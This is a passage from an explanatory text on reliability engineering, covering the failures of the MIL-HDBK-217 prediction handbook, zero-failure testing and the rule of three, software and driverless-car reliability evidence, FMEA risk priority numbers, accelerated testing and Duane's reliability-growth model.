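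A buyer might forgive all this if the predictions put the radios in the right order. One way to check is to rank the radios from 1 to 9 by predicted MTBF, with D and E sharing rank 4.5, and again by observed MTBF. The squared differences between the two ranks add up to 55.5, which gives a rank correlation of

1 − (6 × 55.5)/(9 × 80) = 0.54

A value of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. Leaving out the tie, the predictions put 24 of the 35 pairs of radios in the right order, while tossing a coin would get 17 or 18 right on average. The predictions may contain some information about which radio is better, but nine radios are too few to be sure, since unrelated rankings would produce a correlation this high about 7 per cent of the time.

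Predictions that correlate moderately with actual reliability can still lead to expensive mistakes. If the army had shortlisted radios with a predicted MTBF of at least 2,000 hours, it would have kept radio E, which averaged 51 hours between failures, and dropped radio C, which averaged 2,174.

### Military and civil products

In 2013 the army's reliability analysts (Jais and others) published a wider comparison, based on a survey of agencies across the Defense Department. It covered communications equipment, missile launchers, aircraft warning systems and training systems. They kept only the predictions based purely on the handbook or its descendants. The predicted MTBF was always higher than the MTBF shown in tests or in use, by a factor of 1.2 to 218. They also found that the predictions were not a sound basis for comparing systems.

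For civil products, by contrast, the predicted MTBF was mostly too low. Peter and colleagues list 14 products, including aircraft controls, computers and circuit boards, whose measured MTBF was between 0.54 and 12.2 times the prediction. Twelve of the 14 did better than predicted, and the median ratio was about four.

One possible reason for the difference is that military contractors had to promise a high MTBF to win contracts. Another is that the handbook's quality factors raise the predicted failure rates of commercial parts, which have improved a lot since the data were collected. Neither the survey nor the civil studies were random samples of electronic products, so they can't give a reliable average error. They do show that a buyer can't correct a prediction by multiplying it by a standard number, because even the direction of the error varies.

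Peter and colleagues describe some of the civil results inaccurately, although the handbook's errors are still large when the results are read correctly. They write that office workstations and PC servers had MTBFs "three orders of magnitude" greater than predicted, or about a thousand times. Their own table gives ratios of 11.8 for the workstations and 7.5 for the servers, about one order of magnitude. They also write that computer equipment in a 1994 study by Wood and Elerath had measured MTBFs well below the predictions, but the table shows them two to five times above.

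In the most notorious prediction, engineers applied a model developed for memory chips that stored about 4,000 bits to chips that stored 64,000, and calculated an MTBF of 13 seconds. The Defense Department issued Revision C in 1979 partly to deal with such cases. Nobody would have believed a figure of 13 seconds, so it probably did less harm than predictions that were wrong by a factor of ten but looked reasonable.

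Handbooks can also give different predictions for the same product. Electronics Cooling cites a board with 70 memory chips, working indoors at 40°C, whose predicted failure rate ranged from 700 to 4,240,460 failures per billion hours. These rates are equivalent to MTBFs of 163 years and ten days.

### Failures that are not on the parts list

One reason for the errors is that most failures of electronic systems no longer begin with a bad part. Peter and colleagues give figures from two surveys, by Pecht and Nash in 1994 and by Denson in 1998:

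| Cause of failure | Pecht and Nash (1994) | Denson (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | 16% | 22% |
| Design | 21% | 9% |
| Manufacturing | 18% | 15% |
| External causes | not given | 12% |
| Software, management and other | 17% | 22% |

The categories add up to only 72 per cent in the first survey and 80 per cent in the second. In some of the remaining cases, technicians may have removed a unit and then found nothing wrong with it. In 1971 parts caused about half the failures in certain aircraft electronics, but by 1990 their share in similar equipment was almost negligible.

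If parts cause 22 per cent of failures, the total failure rate is about 4.5 times the rate from parts alone. If they cause 16 per cent, it is about 6.3 times. Even a perfect prediction of part failures would therefore overstate the MTBF of the whole system by the same factor. This could explain much of the optimism in the military predictions, though not an error of 218 times. It makes the civil results more surprising, because the handbook predictions left out most causes of failure and were still too high. They must have overstated the number of part failures by more than the number of failures they left out.

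### What the critics think went wrong

Engineers have objected to the handbook almost since it first appeared. In 1969 an engineer named Codier called the traditional prediction a "flimsy house of cards" with almost no connection to how people developed hardware. The draft of Revision B he was reading used up to five factors for a single part and listed 23 influences on a forecast's accuracy. He complained that engineers were defining new constants whose values they could not determine.

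Later critics, including Peter and colleagues, object most to the constant failure rate and to the lack of any failure mechanism behind the numbers. The environment factor shows the second problem because it multiplies the rate by 4 for any vehicle, regardless of how much the equipment vibrates, how damp it gets or how often it heats up and cools down. Solder joints fail mainly from repeated heating and bending, so two vehicles with the same factor can put very different stress on them. Electronics Cooling mentions a Westinghouse radar that was used in a fighter, in a bomber and on a ship's mast, each with its own configuration and maintenance needs.

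The data also age quickly. When the Defense Department last revised the handbook, in 1995, the smallest features on a typical chip were about 500 nanometres wide. By the time Peter and colleagues wrote, they had shrunk to 22 nanometres, and several components that did not exist in 1995 had become common. An engineer who can't find a part in the handbook has to use the failure rate of the nearest older one. Collecting better data is difficult because a phone or laptop may be on the market for only about two years, which leaves little time to record failures before the next model replaces it.

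A wrong factor can also lead to a worse design. The handbook uses steady temperature as its main measure of thermal stress, so designers who want a lower predicted failure rate cool the chips. Military planners used predictions of this kind to set temperature limits of 60°C for chips in the F-22 fighter and 65°C for those in the Comanche helicopter. At one time, the Comanche's electronics had to be cooled to as low as −40°C to meet the limit. Engineers knew that the resulting swings in temperature would cause condensation and new kinds of failure. The programmes later changed their requirements slightly, but could not recover the cost of the delay.

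Most of these critics favour physics of failure, and Peter and colleagues work at a University of Maryland centre that has developed software for it. Their loose treatment of the civil results is a reason to check their figures, but their main finding has other support. Kosinski and colleagues, who come from the space industry and still see uses for the handbook, write that everyone in the industry knows it gives incorrect failure rates. The case for physics of failure is less well documented. Peter and colleagues call it scientifically superior, but do not compare its predictions with field results for a similar list of products.

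### The defence of the handbook

Defenders reply that the critics are testing the handbook for something it was never meant to do. Seymour Morris, who worked on it at the Air Force's Rome Laboratory, wrote in 1990 that it was not intended to predict field reliability and "does not do a very good job in an absolute sense". The Department of Defense likewise warns readers never to assume that a prediction represents the reliability users will measure. That measurement also depends on maintenance practices, operator skill and how a failure is defined, none of which the handbook covers.

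By this account, engineers should use predictions to compare designs, find the parts that contribute most to the failure rate, and decide where to add cooling or backups. Some of the uses the Department of Defense lists need a roughly accurate prediction, although it claims that none requires the prediction to match field results. One is to judge whether a reported number of failures is normal or a sign of trouble, which an engineer can't do if the expected number is wrong by a factor of ten. Deciding whether to add a backup also depends on how often the first unit will fail.

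The claim about comparisons is stronger, but it covers two kinds of comparison. The nine radios and the 2013 survey are evidence against using predictions to choose between different suppliers' products. Neither covers a comparison between two versions of one radio that differ only in a detail such as the voltage across a capacitor. Most of the errors affect both versions equally and cancel out, so the handbook can identify the better version if its voltage factor is roughly right. The Comanche's cooling system suggests that the factor may not be accurate enough for this.

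Other defenders accept that the old handbook is poor and recommend its successors. Telcordia SR-332, from the telephone industry, lets engineers combine its handbook rates with results from laboratory tests and field use. 217Plus, which the Defense Department funded, adds up the parts' failure rates and then adjusts the total for the quality of design, manufacturing and management. It can also start from the field record of an earlier product. A group of French companies, mostly in aerospace and defence, developed FIDES, first published in 2004 and last updated in 2022. It accounts for each phase of a product's use and includes an audit of the manufacturer.

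IEEE 1413, a standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, provides a framework for judging such methods. Its companion guide asks what each method discloses and takes into account. Peter and colleagues adapted its comparison, which includes these answers:

| Question | MIL-HDBK-217F | SR-332 | 217Plus | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it identify sources of uncertainty? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
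| Does it give confidence levels? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it identify failure modes and mechanisms? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Can users add their own failure data? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The newer methods clearly disclose more, but a fully disclosed method can still give the wrong failure rate, and there is little evidence that the newer ones predict better. In a 2013 study of cooling fans by Oh and others, the errors were 469 to 663 per cent with MIL-HDBK-217 and 70 to 300 per cent with SR-332. SR-332 did better, but its predictions could still be wrong by a factor of four. Kosinski and colleagues describe SR-332 as less conservative than the military handbook, "implying more accurate", but a less conservative method is more accurate only where the handbook predicts too many failures. In the 2013 defence survey the handbook predicted too few, so a less conservative method would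 have made the errors worse.

FIDES addresses more of the critics' objections than the other methods, but it needs extensive information about how manufacturers make each part and how customers will use it. Designers rarely have that information early in a project, when buyers most want a prediction.

### Still in use in 2026

The handbook remained in use after several attempts to replace it. In a 2008 survey by the Crane Division of the Naval Surface Warfare Center, 80 per cent of respondents still used it. The division planned a Revision G covering newer components, and McLeish's *Enhancing MIL-HDBK-217 Reliability Predictions with Physics of Failure Methods* describes a Defense Department project to update the handbook in several phases. Neither effort seems to have produced a new edition. Intertek Inform's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (2022), a catalogue entry for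 a one-page notice validating Revision F, gives its status as current. In 2026, the list of versions in EverySpec's *MIL-HDBK-217 Rev. E* still ended with the changes of February 1995.

Engineers who keep using the handbook often correct it. Some apply growth factors that lower the old failure rates to allow for better manufacturing, but these factors don't extend beyond 2010. Others use a supplementary standard, ANSI/VITA 51.1, which adjusts the quality factors for commercial parts from known makers but doesn't fully cover modern chips.

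Kosinski and colleagues recommend using a handbook only when better data are missing. They prefer the record of similar equipment in orbit, then life testing on the ground. But chip makers' tests often cover the silicon and not the package around it, and some makers publish only the last few years of results, which hides earlier failures. Records from orbit may contain no failures, in which case dividing failures by hours of operation gives an implausible failure rate of zero.

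## What a test without failures can show

A record with no failures limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. If satellite filters failed once every 1,000 hours on average, fewer than one in 20,000 would run for 10,000 hours without failing. An engineer who has seen a filter run that long can rule out that rate. A rate of one failure in 20,000 hours remains quite possible, because about 61 per cent of such filters would last 10,000 hours. The AGREE committee wanted suppliers to pass demonstration tests, which rest on the same reasoning.

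### Choosing the number of trials

Suppose a car maker wants airbags that inflate in at least 999 crashes out of 1,000. If the true reliability is R and the trials are independent, the chance that n airbags in a row all inflate is R^n. The maker needs enough trials that an airbag with a reliability of only 0.999 would very probably fail at least once. For 95 per cent confidence, this means

R^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05/ln R

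With R at 0.999, the right-hand side is −2.9957/−0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the maker has to fire 2,995 airbags without a failure. Each extra nine in the required reliability multiplies the number of trials by about ten:

| Required reliability | Trials for 95% confidence | Trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.9999 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

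The 95 per cent confidence level means that if the airbags had a reliability of 0.999 or less, at most 5 per cent of such tests would end without a failure. It is not the probability that this design meets the requirement, because that probability also depends on what the maker knew about the design beforehand.

Good products often fail such a test. An airbag design that fails once in 2,000 crashes fails half as often as the requirement allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. To pass nine times out of ten, it would have to fail no more than once in about 28,000 crashes. If the maker plans to allow one failure, the test needs about 4,740 airbags, and the design that fails once in 2,000 still passes less than a third of the time. Either way, the maker must decide what counts as a failure before the test begins.

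### The rule of three

When the failure probability p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. The condition (1 − p)^n = 0.05 then becomes np ≈ 2.996, so after n trials without a failure the 95 per cent upper limit on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also applies to hours of operation if the failure rate λ is constant. The chance of no failure in t hours is then exp(−λt), which equals 0.05 when λt is 2.996, so the upper limit on the rate is about 3/t. If pumps have run for 30,000 hours in total without a failure, their failure rate is probably below one per 10,000 hours.

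For civil airliners, a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. Such a strict requirement is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

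Testing many copies at once doesn't shorten the test enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail on one ten-hour flight in a billion, a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. The average wait for one failure would be about 114,000 years with ten copies on test and 114 years with 10,000. They add that such systems usually cost too much to test more than ten.

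Some requirements have since become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the protection system of the UK EPR, a proposed British nuclear reactor, was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in a billion. The limit for Sizewell B, an earlier British reactor, was one in ten million.

### Accelerated testing

Engineers can shorten a test by using the product more often or by putting it under more stress. Suppose the kettle manufacturer wants to show that its redesigned kettle has a two-year reliability of 0.99, which requires 299 kettles to survive 2,920 boils each. This takes two years at the household pace, but a machine that boils each kettle every ten minutes finishes in about 20 days. The shortcut assumes that only boiling wears out the kettle, so the test would miss failures caused by age, such as those from a rubber seal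 that hardens over two years.

The manufacturer can also test fewer kettles by boiling each one more often. Under a Weibull distribution the cumulative hazard is proportional to t^β, so doubling the number of boils multiplies it by 2^β. If the new design wears out like the old one, with a shape parameter of 1.7, that factor is 3.25, and 92 kettles that survive 5,840 boils provide the same evidence of two-year reliability as 299 that survive 2,920. If the new kettle has a constant hazard rate instead, the test of 92 kettles demonstrates a two-year reliability of only 0.984.

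Using results from a test at raised stress to estimate the failure rate at lower stress requires a model of the failure mechanism, such as the Arrhenius relation. For the corroding chips, the acceleration factor between 55°C and 85°C was about 8, so running 375 of them at 85°C for 1,000 hours each is equivalent to 3 million chip-hours at 55°C. If none fails, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one failure per million hours at 55°C. But if the activation energy is really 0.5 electronvolts instead of 0.7, the factor is only 4.4, and the upper limit rises to 1.8 failures per million hours.

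The engineer must also assume that chips fail by the same mechanism in the test as in use. A chip that passes a test in steady heat may soon fail in a car, where the temperature keeps changing. Too much heat can also make a good chip fail the test, for example by softening its plastic package at a temperature it would never reach in service.

### Why a deterministic program fails at random

Software doesn't wear out, and a program gives the same answer every time it gets the same input in the same internal state. Butler and Finelli accept that, in this sense, a program is either correct or incorrect and its reliability has no meaning. Its failures are random only because nobody can predict which inputs it will receive.

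In their model, each input has the same small probability p of causing a failure, and the program receives K inputs an hour. The chance that it fails within t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − exp(−Kpt)

The time to failure again follows an exponential distribution, so the rule of three applies to software too. A flight-control program that reads its sensors ten times a second receives 360,000 inputs on a ten-hour flight. For it to fail on no more than one flight in a billion, the chance of failure per input must be below about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

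The same reasoning applies to design faults in hardware. Littlewood and Strigini argue that building a complicated function out of circuits instead of code would not avoid the problem, because the circuits would be about as hard to get right. Testing more copies adds evidence about design faults only if the copies are tested under different conditions.

Raising the stress to accelerate testing mostly doesn't work for software. A shelf that holds 100 kilograms will also hold 50, but a program that processes 10,000 orders an hour may fail on a single order dated 29 February. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers can't rely on this kind of safety margin because programs fail on particular combinations of events rather than when some measurable stress becomes too great. They regard stress tests of software as a way to find faults, not to measure reliability.

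Testers can, however, supply inputs faster than they arrive in real use. Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to expect one failure at a target rate of one in a billion ten-hour missions, if each test lasted a tenth of a second. A program that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years, one that receives an input every hour about 32 years, and one that receives an input every month 16 days. They doubted that many systems could benefit, because systems that receive inputs less often usually do more work on each one, and someone has to check every answer.

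By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought that faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts then concern the simulator and the "test oracle", which decides whether an answer is correct. Suppose there is a one in 100 chance that the program has a serious fault that the oracle will always overlook. A program with that fault would still pass every test, so no number of passes can reduce the chance of such a fault below one in 100.

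### Testing what users will do

How often a program fails depends on which inputs it receives. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) define the operational profile as the probability distribution of those inputs in real use. They add that an "input" may have to include everything the program has received since it last started, because many programs store information from earlier inputs.

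Suppose a program for calculating drug doses gives a wrong answer for one adult in 10,000 and one infant in 100. In a general hospital where 2 per cent of the patients are infants, the failure probability is

0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0003

In a children's hospital where 60 per cent of patients are infants and the rest get adult doses, the same program fails on 0.6 per cent of prescriptions, about 20 times as often.

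Suppose the tester runs 3,000 adult prescriptions. There is a 74 per cent chance that the program gets them all right, in which case the tester may conclude from the rule of three that it fails less than once in 1,000 prescriptions. That is true for adults, but the children's hospital would see a wrong dose about once in every 166 prescriptions. If the tester had drawn the 3,000 cases at random from that hospital's records, the program would almost certainly have failed several times.

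A tester who deliberately chooses awkward cases will find more faults than one who samples at random, but can't calculate a failure rate from the number of passes without knowing how common such cases are in use. For a product used on patients, one solution is to test it on adults and infants separately and weight the two results by each group's share of the patients.

Littlewood and Strigini knew of industrial projects in which the profile was realistic enough that later use confirmed the predictions. But they saw no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Changing the program causes a similar problem, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Strictly, the count of failure-free hours starts again after each repair, although models of improvement during testing are designed to use the earlier hours too.

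### An even chance of lasting as long again

The rule of three gives a limit on the failure rate, but someone about to use a program may prefer to know the chance that it will keep working. Suppose the program has run for t₀ hours without failing. If its failure rate is λ, the chance of it running that long without a failure was exp(−λt₀).

Littlewood and Strigini start with a flat prior, which treats every value of λ as equally plausible before the test. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, multiplies this prior by exp(−λt₀). Scaling the result so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives the density t₀ exp(−λt₀). The chance of surviving t more hours is the average of exp(−λt) over that density:

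∫₀^∞ exp(−λt) t₀ exp(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. It has one chance in ten of lasting 9,000 more hours, and about one in 1,000 of lasting a million more. A program would have to run for a billion hours without failing to have an even chance of surviving another billion.

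This agrees with the rule of three, because the same density puts 95 per cent of the probability on failure rates below 3/t₀. Littlewood and Strigini concede that a flat prior is unrealistic, since engineers nearly always know something about a program before testing it. They therefore asked how confident an observer must be beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer had to give the program a 45.8 per cent chance of lasting that long before the test began. The test raised this to 50 per cent, so the observer already had nearly all of that confidence before the test.

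### Evidence from design and process

An observer may have good reasons for a strong prior, such as careful development methods, a simple design, or a mathematical proof that the program has certain properties. Very reliable software does exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches, which reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers had learned how reliable the switches were by using a great many of them.

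Success on earlier projects gives only limited confidence in the next one. If a development method has produced n products and all of them met their targets, a flat prior on the method's chance of success gives the next product a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting its target. After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target. This calculation assumes that the ten products really were ultra-reliable, which few companies could show, and that the new one resembles them. Proofs also give limited confidence, because they can contain errors and they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may leave out something important.

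In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argued that careful development makes it more likely that a program has no faults at all, but doesn't directly show that its failure rate is below, say, one in a million. Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have used this idea in conservative Bayesian inference, a method for assessors who can defend one or two statements about their prior beliefs but not a whole prior distribution. The assessor calculates the result for the most pessimistic prior distribution that agrees with those statements.

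Suppose a railway signal controller has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, and an assessor was 90 per cent sure beforehand that it had no dangerous faults. The assessor has no opinion about the failure rate if there is a fault. A high rate would probably have caused a failure during the test, and a very low one would probably cause none in the next 1,000 hours. The worst case lies in between, at about one failure in 1,390 hours. A controller with that rate survives 1,000 hours with a probability of 0.487 and 2,000 hours with a probability of 0.487², or 0.237. The chance that the controller survives the next 1,000 hours, given that it survived the first, is therefore at least

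(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.237)/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.487) = 0.974

The flat prior gave only 0.5. If the assessor had been 50 per cent sure that there were no faults, the figure would have been 0.83.

The improvement is large, but it depends on the basis for the 90 per cent. Over a very long period, the guaranteed chance of survival falls towards 0.9, the figure the assessor started with. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting evidence that could support such a figure, for example on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Zhao and colleagues address a similar difficulty by using a set of plausible priors and reporting the range of results.

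Regulators have mostly avoided the problem. In 1993, the guidance for airliner software set no numerical limit on software errors and relied on good development practice, which Littlewood and Strigini considered far short of the assurance needed. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes an uneasy compromise in IEC 61508, an international safety standard that highly recommends statistical testing at the strictest safety level but also notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

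Another response is to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate protection. About 30,000 realistic demands without a failure can support a claim of no more than one failure in 10,000, and such a test is often affordable. Littlewood and Strigini later denied that they had set a universal limit of this kind. The reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence.

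### What 271 million driverless miles can settle

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they caused no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so the rule of three gives 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death.

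Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. It added about 50 million of these between April and June, and at that pace it would have passed 275 million in early July. But the fleet has not been on a failure-free test. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts here follow from its published differences and percentages:

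| Outcome | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Crash in which any airbag inflated | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. Even for the most serious crashes, the count was three, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is at least 85 per cent if the benchmark is right.

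The benchmark is harder to check than the count. Human drivers don't report all their crashes to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes are missing from the records and raises the benchmark accordingly. Without this correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but lacks the data to adjust for the time of day.

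The definition of a crash matters even more. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that federal records list 797 Waymo crashes in six months, because companies must report any physical contact with a vehicle, person or property. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour, and few human drivers would have called the police about such collisions.

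The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of American car insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, researchers judged which crashes of automated vehicles a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 for Waymo in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had. Human drivers would therefore have had about 200, so even if the researchers had missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, its rate would still be 36 per cent lower.

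The results differed between cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives crash rates 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures show 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures are compatible because they cover different kinds of crash and different periods, but the gap between them is a reason not to quote a single percentage for the safety of driverless cars.

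Critics also object to the comparison with average drivers. Infobae reports that, according to some of them, comparing new cars full of sensors with human drivers, some of whom are distracted or in old cars, mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on present road safety, for which the average driver is the right comparison. That is a fair answer to a question about replacing today's traffic, but it doesn't show whether the cars are safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo says the public data needed to calculate such a driver's crash rate don't exist.

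The mileage is strong evidence that the cars have fewer injury crashes, including serious ones, than average drivers on the same streets. It isn't yet enough to show whether they cause fewer deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) notes that Waymo hasn't driven far enough to report fatal crashes separately. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would have one death or none over that distance about one time in five.

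If driverless cars were only 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a test would take much longer to show it. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and driverless cars about 44 on average. The number of deaths caused by driverless cars would have a standard deviation of about 6.6, so the test would have only about an even chance of showing the difference with 95 per cent confidence. Far fewer miles will be enough if the true reduction in deaths is as large as the reduction in serious injuries.

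These figures apply only to the conditions in which Waymo collected them. The comparison leaves out motorways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The miles also cover more than one design, because Waymo releases new software. A serious fault introduced in the latest release could be in thousands of cars at once, and the miles driven on earlier releases would not have tested it.

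## Finding and removing the causes of failure

A manufacturer can make a product more reliable without knowing how reliable it is. Suppose the kettle manufacturer develops an office coffee machine that grinds beans and heats water in a boiler. It has no failure records for such a machine and can't afford a test of many thousands of hours. Its engineers can still ask how the machine might fail, make prototypes fail on purpose, and correct the causes they find.

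### Listing failures on paper

Reliability engineers begin with a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which needs only a design on paper. A team goes through the parts and writes down how each could fail, what would happen next, and what would prevent or reveal the failure. Because the list can run to hundreds of lines, the team usually rates each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection, with 10 as the worst. The product of the three ratings is the risk priority number (RPN), and the team works first on the failure modes with the highest RPNs.

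| Failure mode | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grinder jams | No coffee until someone clears it | 4 | 8 | 5 | 160 |
| Water valve sticks open | Water floods the kitchen | 7 | 3 | 6 | 126 |
| Boiler switch sticks closed | Boiler overheats and may burst | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |

The grinder ranks first and the boiler, which could kill someone, ranks last. Some teams also set a cut-off. In 2026, *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* selected only failure modes with an RPN of at least 100 for further study, to keep their number manageable. With the same cut-off, the coffee machine's designers would leave the boiler unchanged.

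The ratings multiplied to give the risk priority number (RPN) are only ranks, so multiplying them makes little sense. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe a hospital scale on which an occurrence rating of 5 means once every six months, 8 means once a month and 9 means once every three or four days. Going from 5 to 8 makes the failure six times as frequent and raises the RPN by 60 per cent, while going from 8 to 9 makes it eight or nine times as frequent but raises the RPN by only 12.5 per cent.

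They also repeat objections by the engineer John Bowles. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as an RPN, and some of them, such as 60, can come from 24 different combinations of ratings, with very different risks. The effect of a small change in one rating also depends on the other two. Adding one point for occurrence raises the grinder's RPN by 20 but the boiler's by 40, which would lift the boiler above the cut-off.

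Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, recommends writing the three ratings side by side as a code, so that sorting the codes puts the most severe failures first. This moves the boiler to the top, but it also puts a failure rated 8-1-1 ahead of one rated 7-9-9, which few engineers would accept. Since 2019 the joint handbook of the American and German car industries has used a table that assigns a priority to each combination of ratings. According to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, the table is meant to stop low ratings for occurrence and detection from cancelling out a high severity rating.

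A better ranking doesn't help with failures that nobody listed. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, and compared the results with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. Thirteen of the incidents involved types of failure that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, an ordinary kind of failure that neither team had thought of. The sample is small, and staff don't report every incident.

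An FMEA also takes time. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in children's hospital care in which staff completed eight of 19 proposed analyses. Seven of the other 11 failed for lack of time. Wheeler never uses the method because he finds the likelihood ratings too subjective, but he concedes that it is better than nothing before production, when there are no data.

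The coffee machine's designers can see without a risk priority number (RPN) that a single switch shouldn't be the only protection against a burst boiler. So they add a fuse that melts and cuts the power if the boiler gets too hot.

### Breaking prototypes on purpose

Engineers can use highly accelerated life testing (HALT) to find some failures they didn't anticipate. According to Gullo's *Highly Accelerated Life Testing*, Gregg Hobbs pioneered and named the method. Engineers put a few prototypes in a chamber and raise the stress in steps until something fails. They find out why, strengthen the weak part and carry on to the next failure. According to the National Research Council, engineers mostly use temperature and vibration because humidity takes too long to have an effect.

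Suppose the coffee machine's display goes blank at 70°C, and a plug on its water sensor shakes loose at four times the vibration of a delivery van. Fixing both faults can be worthwhile even though no office is that hot and no van shakes that hard. Prototypes vary in strength, like the toolbox brackets, and if an ordinary plug comes loose at four times the normal load, a badly fitted one may come loose on the way to the customer. A clip that costs a few pence makes this much less likely.

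Some failures under extreme stress, like the softened chip packages mentioned earlier, would never happen in use. The engineers therefore have to understand the mechanism of each failure before deciding whether to prevent it.

HALT can't provide a failure rate, although its name includes the words "life testing". Collins, Freels and colleagues found that engineers confuse it with the accelerated life testing described earlier, which keeps the design fixed in order to estimate life in normal use. Suppose three improved prototypes each survive ten hours at four times the normal vibration. If life is inversely proportional to the fifth power of the vibration, this equals 30,720 hours of normal use in total, and by the rule of three the failure rate is probably below one per 10,000 hours. If the power is three, it equals only 1,920 hours, and the rate is probably below one per 640 hours. Testing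 three machines this way isn't enough to determine which power is right.

*A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* (2015), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, accepts that HALT can help find weaknesses. It mainly examines the more doubtful practice of claiming a reliability figure because a few units survived a very high stress.

### Duane's straight line

After HALT, the manufacturer runs its prototypes under normal office conditions. Whenever one fails, the engineers look for the cause, change the design and resume the test. In 1964 J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, published records of such programmes for aircraft equipment. He plotted total failures against total test time on logarithmic axes, and the points lay roughly on a straight line.

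A straight line on those axes is a power law:

N(t) = a t^b, or ln N(t) = ln a + b ln t

N(t) is the expected number of failures after t hours of testing, and b is the slope of the line. In the 1970s Larry Crow, a statistician with the US Army, turned this into a probability model in which the number of failures in any interval has a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent events. The current failure rate is the derivative of N(t), and the current MTBF is its inverse:

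r(t) = a b t^(b−1) and MTBF(t) = 1/r(t)

If b is below 1, the machine is becoming more reliable. If b is 1, its failure rate is constant, and if b is above 1, it is becoming less reliable.

Suppose the coffee machine's failures follow N(t) = 0.5 t^0.6. The failure rate is then 0.3 t^−0.4, and the current MTBF is t^0.4/0.3.

| Hours of testing | Expected failures so far | Average MTBF so far (hours) | Current MTBF (hours) |
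|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.9 | 12.6 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 31.5 | 31.7 | 53 |
| 10,000 | 126 | 80 | 133 |

The average is lower than the current MTBF because it includes failures whose causes the engineers have since removed.

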